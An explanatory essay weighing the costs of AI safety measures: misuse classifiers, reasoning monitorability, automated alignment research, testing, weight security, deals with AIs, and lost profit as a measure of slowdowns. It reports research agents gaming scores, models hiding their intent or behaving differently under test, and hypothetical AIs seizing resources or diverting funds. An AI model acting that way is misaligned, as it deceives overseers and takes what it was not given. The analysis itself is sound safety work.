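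OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can judge a model's behavior from its reasoning. In some, researchers changed a task, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had influenced the model. In others, the monitor had to predict whether the model had exploited a flaw in how its work was scored. In almost every setting, monitors that could see the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs didn't noticeably change how easy the models were to monitor.

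OpenAI calls the cost of readable reasoning a monitorability tax. A large model can do more of its thinking in its internal calculations, while a smaller one has to write more of it down. A developer can therefore make reasoning easier to monitor by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be about as capable, but it uses more inference compute. If, for illustration, it costs a quarter as much per token but writes six times as many tokens, inference costs 1.5 times as much. Customers may also wait longer for answers.

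The developer gives up a little ability compared with spending the same extra compute on longer reasoning by the large model. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once and tested them on mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off could differ in other work.

According to an earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, another drawback is that a developer may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning itself, because models can learn to hide their intent and still cheat.

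*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a cheaper check. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult problems. These scores show how readable the models' reasoning is by default, but a model trying to hide something might write clear reasoning that left out its real aim. OpenAI's evaluations have a similar limit, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

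Developers can also monitor the agents they use for their own work, which uses inference compute and sometimes staff time to review what the monitor flags.

### Automated alignment research

AI can make some safety research much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattering users and complying with jailbreaks. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the teams worked for up to 48 hours.

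Chen and colleagues measured how much each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on several tests. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, even if it closed half of the gap on another. They also rejected methods that caused a statistically significant loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check could have missed a small loss in capability.

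The best methods improved the models on all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each of their 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems, so their work cost up to about $5,000 per problem. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training. Five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, at a total cost of about $130. Running all five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960.

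This comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas after seeing results and the people couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

In an early trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the score covers only ten problems, and Sonnet 5 had been aiming to do well on the same kind of test, so 65% may overstate performance on other problems.

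Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. The agents mostly resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

There are more serious doubts about automating research that nobody knows how to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research requires judgments that are hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer might then wrongly believe that its next model is safe, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. Cheap automated research could therefore increase risk if it led a developer to cut short a delay.

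### Testing before release and internal use

A developer can test a finished model for dangerous behaviour before customers or its own researchers use it. The work itself is fairly cheap, and the main expense is usually the delay. Sharma and colleagues estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours on the bug bounty for the first misuse classifiers, which would have cost about $700,000 at $150 an hour. In the earlier invented example of a delayed model, each day of delay cost between $1.6 million and $33 million.

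Tests lower risk only if somebody acts on the results. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, tests detect 60% of these flaws, and the developer fixes or withholds 80% of the models found to be flawed. Testing then removes 48% of the risk from such flaws. If the developer acts in only 20% of cases, testing removes 12%. False alarms also cost money. If the tests wrongly flag 5% of safe models, then testing 100 models produces, on average, six correct alarms and 4.5 false ones.

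Outside evaluators working inside the company could help with both detection and response. They can examine models and records that the public never sees, and a developer may find it harder to ignore a problem that outsiders know about. The arrangement takes staff time and puts the developer's trade secrets at some risk. METR's work at Anthropic shows that it is possible, but METR estimated the speed of progress, not how much risk the arrangement removed.

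Testing can have direct results, though. During the bug bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to come from an error in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model. Part of an answer could get through after the classifier had flagged it, which testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves time for such tests. Whether two weeks is long enough depends on the results and on whether Anthropic extends the wait if the tests reveal a problem.

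### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans. Developers can make theft harder by isolating the computers that hold the weights and limiting what staff can copy from them or connect to them. Both measures hinder research.

Small losses of speed add up because they last as long as the restrictions do. If security slowed capability research by a hypothetical 10%, a year's work would take about 41 days longer, nearly as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. Developers don't publish the real percentages. They also have good reason not to publish how well their defences perform, because attackers could use that information.

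The value of security depends heavily on the developer's other safety measures. Suppose classifiers block 95% of misuse attempts, but there is a 20% chance that thieves steal and publish the weights, after which the classifiers block nothing. On average, the developer prevents 76% of attempts. Halving the classifiers' failure rate would raise this to 78%, while halving the chance of theft would raise it to 85.5%.

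Once a developer has good classifiers, it may gain more from expensive security than from improving them further, even though classifiers look like far better value when considered alone. Filtering the training data helps somewhat if the model is stolen, but thieves able to break into a frontier developer could probably afford to undo the filtering's effects.

### Making deals with AIs

Some proposals aim to reduce the risk from misaligned AIs by giving the AIs less reason to act against the developer. These proposals could be very cheap to carry out, but no developer has shown that they work.

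Developers could satisfy a model's unintended preferences when doing so costs little. Reinforcement learning might, for example, leave a model wanting high scores for their own sake. The developer could promise to record a high score for it as long as it behaves well. This would cost almost nothing and remove one motive for cheating or escaping. The approach would fail if the model also wanted something else, or if it kept wanting more.

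Another idea is to pay AIs that are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain small gain to a gamble on a large one. Suppose an AI has a probability $p$ of seizing resources worth $R$ and gets nothing if it fails. If it values an amount $x$ at $x^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, it prefers a guaranteed payment of at least

$$p^{1/a} R.$$

Let $R$ be $100 trillion and $p$ be 10%. A risk-neutral AI ($a = 1$) would demand $10 trillion. At $a = 0.5$ it would demand $1 trillion, but at $a = 0.1$ it would accept $10,000.

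The payment also depends on how well the developer has secured and monitored the AI. If the AI with $a = 0.1$ had a 50% chance of success instead of 10%, it would demand about $98 billion. So paying AIs may be cheap only if the developer has already paid for strong security.

The developer would have to train the AI to be risk-averse and check that the training worked. It would also have to convince the AI to trust the developer's promise. Developers could test small versions of both ideas at little cost, but a model that accepts a deal in an experiment might still reject it when it has a real opportunity to escape.

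### Why misuse safeguards have the best data

Misuse classifiers are separate from the model they protect, so a developer can easily measure the extra compute they use. The developer can also run them on millions of real requests and count how many they would block. Testers can act as attackers, and after each attempt it is fairly clear whether they got the answer they wanted.

Misalignment is much harder to measure. The worst failures might happen rarely, or only when a model has a real chance of success. A model that behaves well in tests could be safe, or it could have recognised that it was being tested. Progress can also make measurement harder, because, as OpenAI points out, when models misbehave less in evaluations there are fewer examples for checking whether monitors can catch misbehaviour.

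The measurements are also hard to compare with each other. Chen and colleagues measure how much of the gap to a perfect score a training method closes, while OpenAI measures how well monitors predict what a model did. One safety measure might raise a model's honesty score from 60% to 80%, while another might raise the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches from 60% to 90%. Choosing between them would require knowing two things that nobody knows: how often a model that fails honesty tests would attempt something catastrophic, and how well the monitor would do against a model trying to evade it.

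Gan values a month of delay by how much it reduces cumulative hazard, and the same unit would be suitable for comparing safety measures. But converting a test score into hazard would require a guess at each step, and the result could easily depend more on those guesses than on the scores.

### A tentative order

| Measure | Risk it addresses | Cost to the developer | Measured effect | Kind of evidence |
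|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers, 2026 design | Help with weapons | About 1% more inference compute; up to 0.05% of requests wrongly refused | One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts | Proxy, with paid human attackers |
| Filtering training data | Help with weapons | Under 1% of training compute; slight losses in nearby subjects | Much less knowledge of the filtered subject; cheap to undo if weights are public | Proxy, on small models |
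| Readable reasoning | Hidden misbehaviour | More inference compute or slightly less ability; limits on training | Monitors do much better than with actions and answers alone | Proxy, in controlled tasks |
| Automated alignment research | Known kinds of misbehaviour | About $4 per agent-hour, plus training compute and staff to build tests | Better scores on unseen tests for all ten problems | Proxy, mostly on small models |
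| Testing and outside evaluators | Misuse and misalignment | Days of delay, staff time, exposure of trade secrets | Finds some flaws; reduction in risk unknown | Individual cases |
| Protecting weights | Theft, and misuse afterwards | Slower research; at least six weeks in Anthropic's case | Unknown | No public measurements |
| Deals with AIs | Misaligned behaviour | Possibly very small | Unknown | Theory |

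Classifiers rank first against misuse for a developer that keeps its weights secret. They are cheap, have the strongest evidence, and can be added to a model that is already trained. Developers have little reason to prefer the first design to the 2026 one. Filtering ranks second, as an addition to classifiers. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on classifiers at all, so it may have to use filtering despite filtering's weaknesses.

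The ranking of measures against misalignment is much less certain. Keeping models' reasoning readable probably deserves priority over automated alignment research because readability might be hard to restore once lost. Automated research also relies on readable reasoning. For example, Chen and colleagues looked for cheating partly by checking the agents' written reasoning. Automated research on known problems is still cheap enough to do at the same time, provided that people build good tests and don't treat high scores as proof that a model is safe.

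Testing and weight protection don't fit into either ranking. They would rank low on measured risk removed per dollar, partly because nobody has measured how much risk they remove, but cheaper measures depend on them. Classifiers protect against misuse only while the developer controls the weights, and developers can't tell whether a training method has worked without testing the model. Developers therefore have to choose these measures together, and attribute some of the delay from an expensive measure to the cheaper ones that depend on it.

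Deals with AIs are worth testing because the experiments would cost little. Until those experiments produce evidence that deals work, a developer that offers its AIs a deal has no grounds for cutting back on the other measures in the table.

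## Why lost profit is an incomplete measure of a slowdown

One common argument about AI safety is that a slowdown costs the developer profit, and developers adopt whatever costs them least. On this view, the best way to make AI safer is to invent cheap safety measures and make slowdowns cheaper.

The argument is partly right. A developer has less reason to reject a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests if it adds 1% to inference compute than if it adds 24%. And a pause that frees chips for waiting customers may not reduce profit. But the argument relies on three assumptions that are only partly true: that lost profit measures what a developer gives up, that cost decides which safety measures it adopts, and that the developer's cost is the one that matters.

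### What profit leaves out

Profit can reasonably stand in for a developer's other aims because most of those aims cost money. A founder who wants to shape how the world uses AI needs chips and researchers, and pays for them with revenue or investors' money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes developers' public-spirited mission statements, then points out that the developers are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors and gain market share.

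But a developer's leaders may also want things that money can't replace. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He thinks the people who run these companies seem to believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will all but decide humanity's future. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström suggests that Amodei is probably driven more by glory and ambition than by commerce.

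Outsiders can't verify such claims about motives, but a developer's motives affect what would persuade it to wait. Suppose a government offers to cover the $1.5 billion cost of the six-week delay in the earlier invented example. A developer that cares only about profit would accept, but one that wants to reach AGI first might refuse because it would still lose six weeks.

The person who decides on a slowdown also faces different losses than the company does. A chief executive who owns 2% of the shares bears only $20 million of a $1 billion loss, but bears the full loss of their job if investors or staff force them out over the delay.

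Staff have shown that they can decide who controls a developer. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Trout considers the threat very credible, partly because California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. A developer can't easily put a price on this kind of loyalty, and a delay might cause no financial loss until a whole team leaves.

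Lost profit also leaves out the chance that a catastrophe wipes out future profits. Most companies can ignore the possibility that their product will destroy the economy, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), as in the other race models, a catastrophe hits every competitor. If a developer's future profits are worth $1 trillion, a delay that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points protects $1 billion of expected profit. In the earlier example, this would turn the $75 million loss into a $925 million gain and reduce the $1.5 billion loss to $500 million.

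### Pressure from people who can't measure safety

A safety measure's cost predicts fairly well whether a developer will adopt it if the people choosing understand the risk and care about it, as they do in Shlegeris's safety-usefulness model. But in his post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris says he thinks the opposite case may well be more important, where a developer is under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then tries to satisfy those people, and what satisfies them may do little for safety.

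Each kind of pressure distorts the choice of safety measures differently. If staff criticise the company without having thought much about the problem, the company will do whatever most easily appeases them. Outside risk assessors have to defend their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on what they can justify to it, and the developer improves those things. A government that writes particular measures into law has to choose them in advance, prefer ones inspectors can verify, and expect companies to lobby for changes.

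In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend 1 unit on better monitoring of its internal agents, which removes 10% of the risk. It can also spend 3 units on a public safety certificate, which removes 1%. Few outsiders understand the monitoring, so it relieves only half a unit's worth of bad press and political trouble, while the certificate relieves 5 units' worth. If the developer cares only about its own costs and this pressure, it gains 2 units from the certificate and would lose half a unit on the monitoring. It therefore buys only the certificate, which costs three times as much and removes a tenth as much risk. If a trusted evaluator could vouch for the monitoring, and this raised the relief to 2 units, the developer would adopt the monitoring too, at the same cost as before.

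Political feasibility, meaning how much effort it takes to get a company to adopt a measure, can therefore matter more than cost. Cost affects feasibility, but so do how easily people understand the request, which groups like it, and whether anyone can check that the company complied. Developers will adopt some measures mostly for show, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to outside audits, but the public can find out whether an audit took place much more easily than whether it made any AI safer.

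The need for verification can even favour expensive measures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the US and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Inspectors can confirm that chips are idle much more easily than they can confirm that a model is aligned, so the two governments might find it easier to agree on a pause than on a cheaper measure. Pauses that outsiders can't inspect, such as Anthropic's pretraining delay, lack this advantage.

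Shlegeris concludes that researchers should design safety measures that work even at a company that doesn't sincerely want them to. This is one reason he has favoured AI control, which outsiders can test more reliably than alignment. But a reader of his post worries that cheap control measures won't stay effective, because many monitors are vulnerable to attack and developers could lose much of the benefit as models get better at hacking.

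### Why a legal limit on risk might not help

A legal limit on risk might seem to solve this problem. If no company could impose more than, say, a 1% annual risk of an AI takeover, developers would have to reduce the actual risk and would look for the cheapest way to do it. Cheaper safety technology would then be valuable again.

Shlegeris doubts that this will happen. He expects companies to impose takeover risks of around 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would consider insane. He thinks governments that believed those numbers would do something much more drastic, such as coordinating internationally, rather than argue over whether to allow 10% or 20%. So if a law requires companies to show that their risk is below some limit, he is almost certain he will think the assessments are wrong, rather than that the limit is too high.

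Suppose the limit is 1%, the real risk is 15% and the official assessment is 0.8%. A measure that halved the real risk wouldn't change the developer's legal position, so the developer would have no legal reason to adopt it, however cheap it was. But the developer would have a strong reason to pay for work that kept the assessment low.

Much of this depends on Shlegeris's high estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.5% a year can more easily imagine a regulator setting a limit of 0.1% and enforcing it. But the regulator would still have to measure the risk, and experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

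### Losses that fall on other people

Profit sometimes gives a developer a reason to prevent other people's losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers the loss rather than the developer. But agencies will pay more for a safer model, so the developer also gains from making it safer.

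The developer may still do too little safety work, because it pays for the work before it negotiates its fees. Suppose $10 million of work would save the agencies $20 million, but the developer can recover only 40% of the savings through higher fees. It would spend $10 million to earn $8 million, so it doesn't do the work. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment in safety, although a very strict minimum could drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday mistakes but not catastrophic risks.

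Fees are even less likely to cover harm to people who never deal with the developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that future generations can't penalise a company for what it does to them.

Some of the harm can come from firms' combined decisions. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that can divert resources from the firms using them. As all firms add AI, their shared risk rises and the agents expect their firms to keep less of their profits, which makes diversion more attractive. Private investors don't account for this effect, so they overestimate what society gains from more AI.

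A catastrophe widens the gap between private and social losses, because a company can't lose more than it has. If it can't pay the damages it owes, it goes bankrupt, and limited liability protects its shareholders from paying the rest.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and the developer that might cause it is worth $1 trillion. A safety measure lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The reduction is worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the developer, because the developer can lose only $1 trillion. If the measure costs $3 billion, society would gain $7 billion overall and the developer would lose $2 billion. A developer that cares only about profit will not adopt the measure until its cost falls below $1 billion, so lowering the cost to $2 billion would not change its decision. If the developer would survive the catastrophe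 and had only a 50% chance of being found liable, the cost would have to fall below $500 million.

Trout looked at whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, a sum that insurers could mostly cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic because they would have had to raise the money from investors. This is out of date for at least Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion available at the end of September 2026, about seven times the damages Trout considered.

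Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay for damage isn't the industry's main problem. He gives at least as much weight to the race for market share, to safety research that also benefits rivals, and to the industry's shared reputation, which one company's serious accident could harm. He is probably right about a $20 billion accident, but no developer could pay for $10 trillion of damage.

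The law could narrow this gap a little. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed making developers liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of fault. Their liability would be capped well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to buy insurance. But if insurance added $20 billion to the $1 trillion in the example, the measure would be worth only $20 million more to whoever paid the damages. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from lawsuits over users' misuse, so their caution would depend on the scheme's rules rather than the threat of damages.

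### What society should pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates how much it would be worth spending if the losses to everyone now alive counted. He models people who divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. His baseline gives no weight to future generations and assumes that the risk arrives after ten years and is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part.

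Jones values a life at about $10 million, as US government agencies do. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. The model's results vary a good deal with its assumptions.

| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
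| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |
| Average of 10 million simulations with varied assumptions | 8.1% |

In 33.1% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. Let $\xi$ be the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, $T$ the number of years before the risk arrives, and $\mathrm{WTP}$ what people would pay to eliminate the avoidable risk, in years of income. Spending is worthwhile only if, approximately,

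$$\xi \times T \times \mathrm{WTP} > 1.$$

In the baseline, the product is $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$. If spending were a fifth as effective, or the starting risk were 0.1%, the product would be below 1 and people would do better to spend nothing. Optimal spending of zero can therefore mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but spending does little to reduce it.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the US should spend at least 1% of its GDP on safety research, or more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly eight times Anthropic's annual compute bill at its third-quarter rate. It's hard to see how anyone could spend that much quickly, and Jones had to guess how effective the spending would be. He also assumes that AI development will go ahead, so his figures don't show whether slowing it down would be a better use of resources. But 65.1% of his simulations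 favoured spending at least 1% of GDP, which makes it difficult to defend a developer's lost profit as an upper limit on what safety is worth.

The difference is much larger for extinction than for a $10 trillion disaster. At Jones's value of a life, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. It would still be worth only $1 billion to a developer that counted only its own $1 trillion. Jones thinks developers' actions have huge effects on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

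### The public cost of waiting

A delay also withholds benefits from the public. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could greatly reduce that number by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it raises average life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the cutoff falls to 33%.

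People can also wait for safety research to lower the risk. Let $m_0$ be the death rate before superintelligence (1/40 a year) and $m_1$ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). If launching now would kill everyone with probability $p$, and safety research lowers that probability at rate $r$, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

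years, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose safety research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, so $r$ is about 0.22. Waiting then helps only if the risk starts above about 10%. At a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is just over three years.

In the same model, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers a small starting risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, and a smaller reduction is enough if the starting risk is larger. Gan's estimates of the reduction from a month's delay range from 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so even the lowest would justify the wait. But those estimates depend on invented scenarios in which the catastrophe is a loss of human control that might not kill everyone. In some of Gan's cases, a month's delay raises the risk, which makes waiting worse for the public as well as for the developer.

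Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay, because 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At the lower rate, a risk reduction of less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough to justify a month's wait.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to launch. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then, if necessary, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He is relatively positive about a leading developer using up its lead on such a pause, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

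Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later. Badly designed rules might slow useful applications without reducing the serious risks. Development might move to less careful companies or countries. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends.

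These arguments concern existing people's lifespans and wellbeing, and Bostrom says they don't by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that they leave out too much. Many people care about future generations, and he thinks most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom plans to consider future generations separately. Including them could easily reverse his results, since they would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a few years' delay.

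How much the public loses also depends on how many developers wait. If only one does, customers can buy a model that is nearly as good from a rival. Under a common rule they can't, even though each developer loses much less profit than it would by waiting alone. A common rule can therefore harm the public more than a single developer's delay does, so lost profit is an especially poor guide to whether such a rule is worth having.

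### What lost profit is still useful for

Lost profit is a good predictor of how strongly a developer will resist a rule. A developer that expects a rule to cost it $1.5 billion will probably lobby harder than one that expects to lose $75 million. Lost profit is a less reliable predictor when the developer's leaders care more about being first than about profit, or when staff would leave over the decision.

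Governments also need an estimate of lost profit if they want to compensate developers. In the example with the $10 trillion catastrophe, a government could pay the developer slightly more than $2 billion to adopt the $3 billion measure, leaving both the developer and everyone else better off. Developers would have an incentive to exaggerate their losses, so the government would need access to their forecasts and compute records. Money can't replace a lost lead, so payments for a delay would work better alongside a common rule.

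Lost profit is also useful for comparing measures that do nearly the same job, such as two misuse classifiers that block the same attacks. But a classifier and a six-week pause reduce different risks, and the public bears more of the burden of the pause, so the classifier's lower cost to the developer isn't enough reason to choose it.
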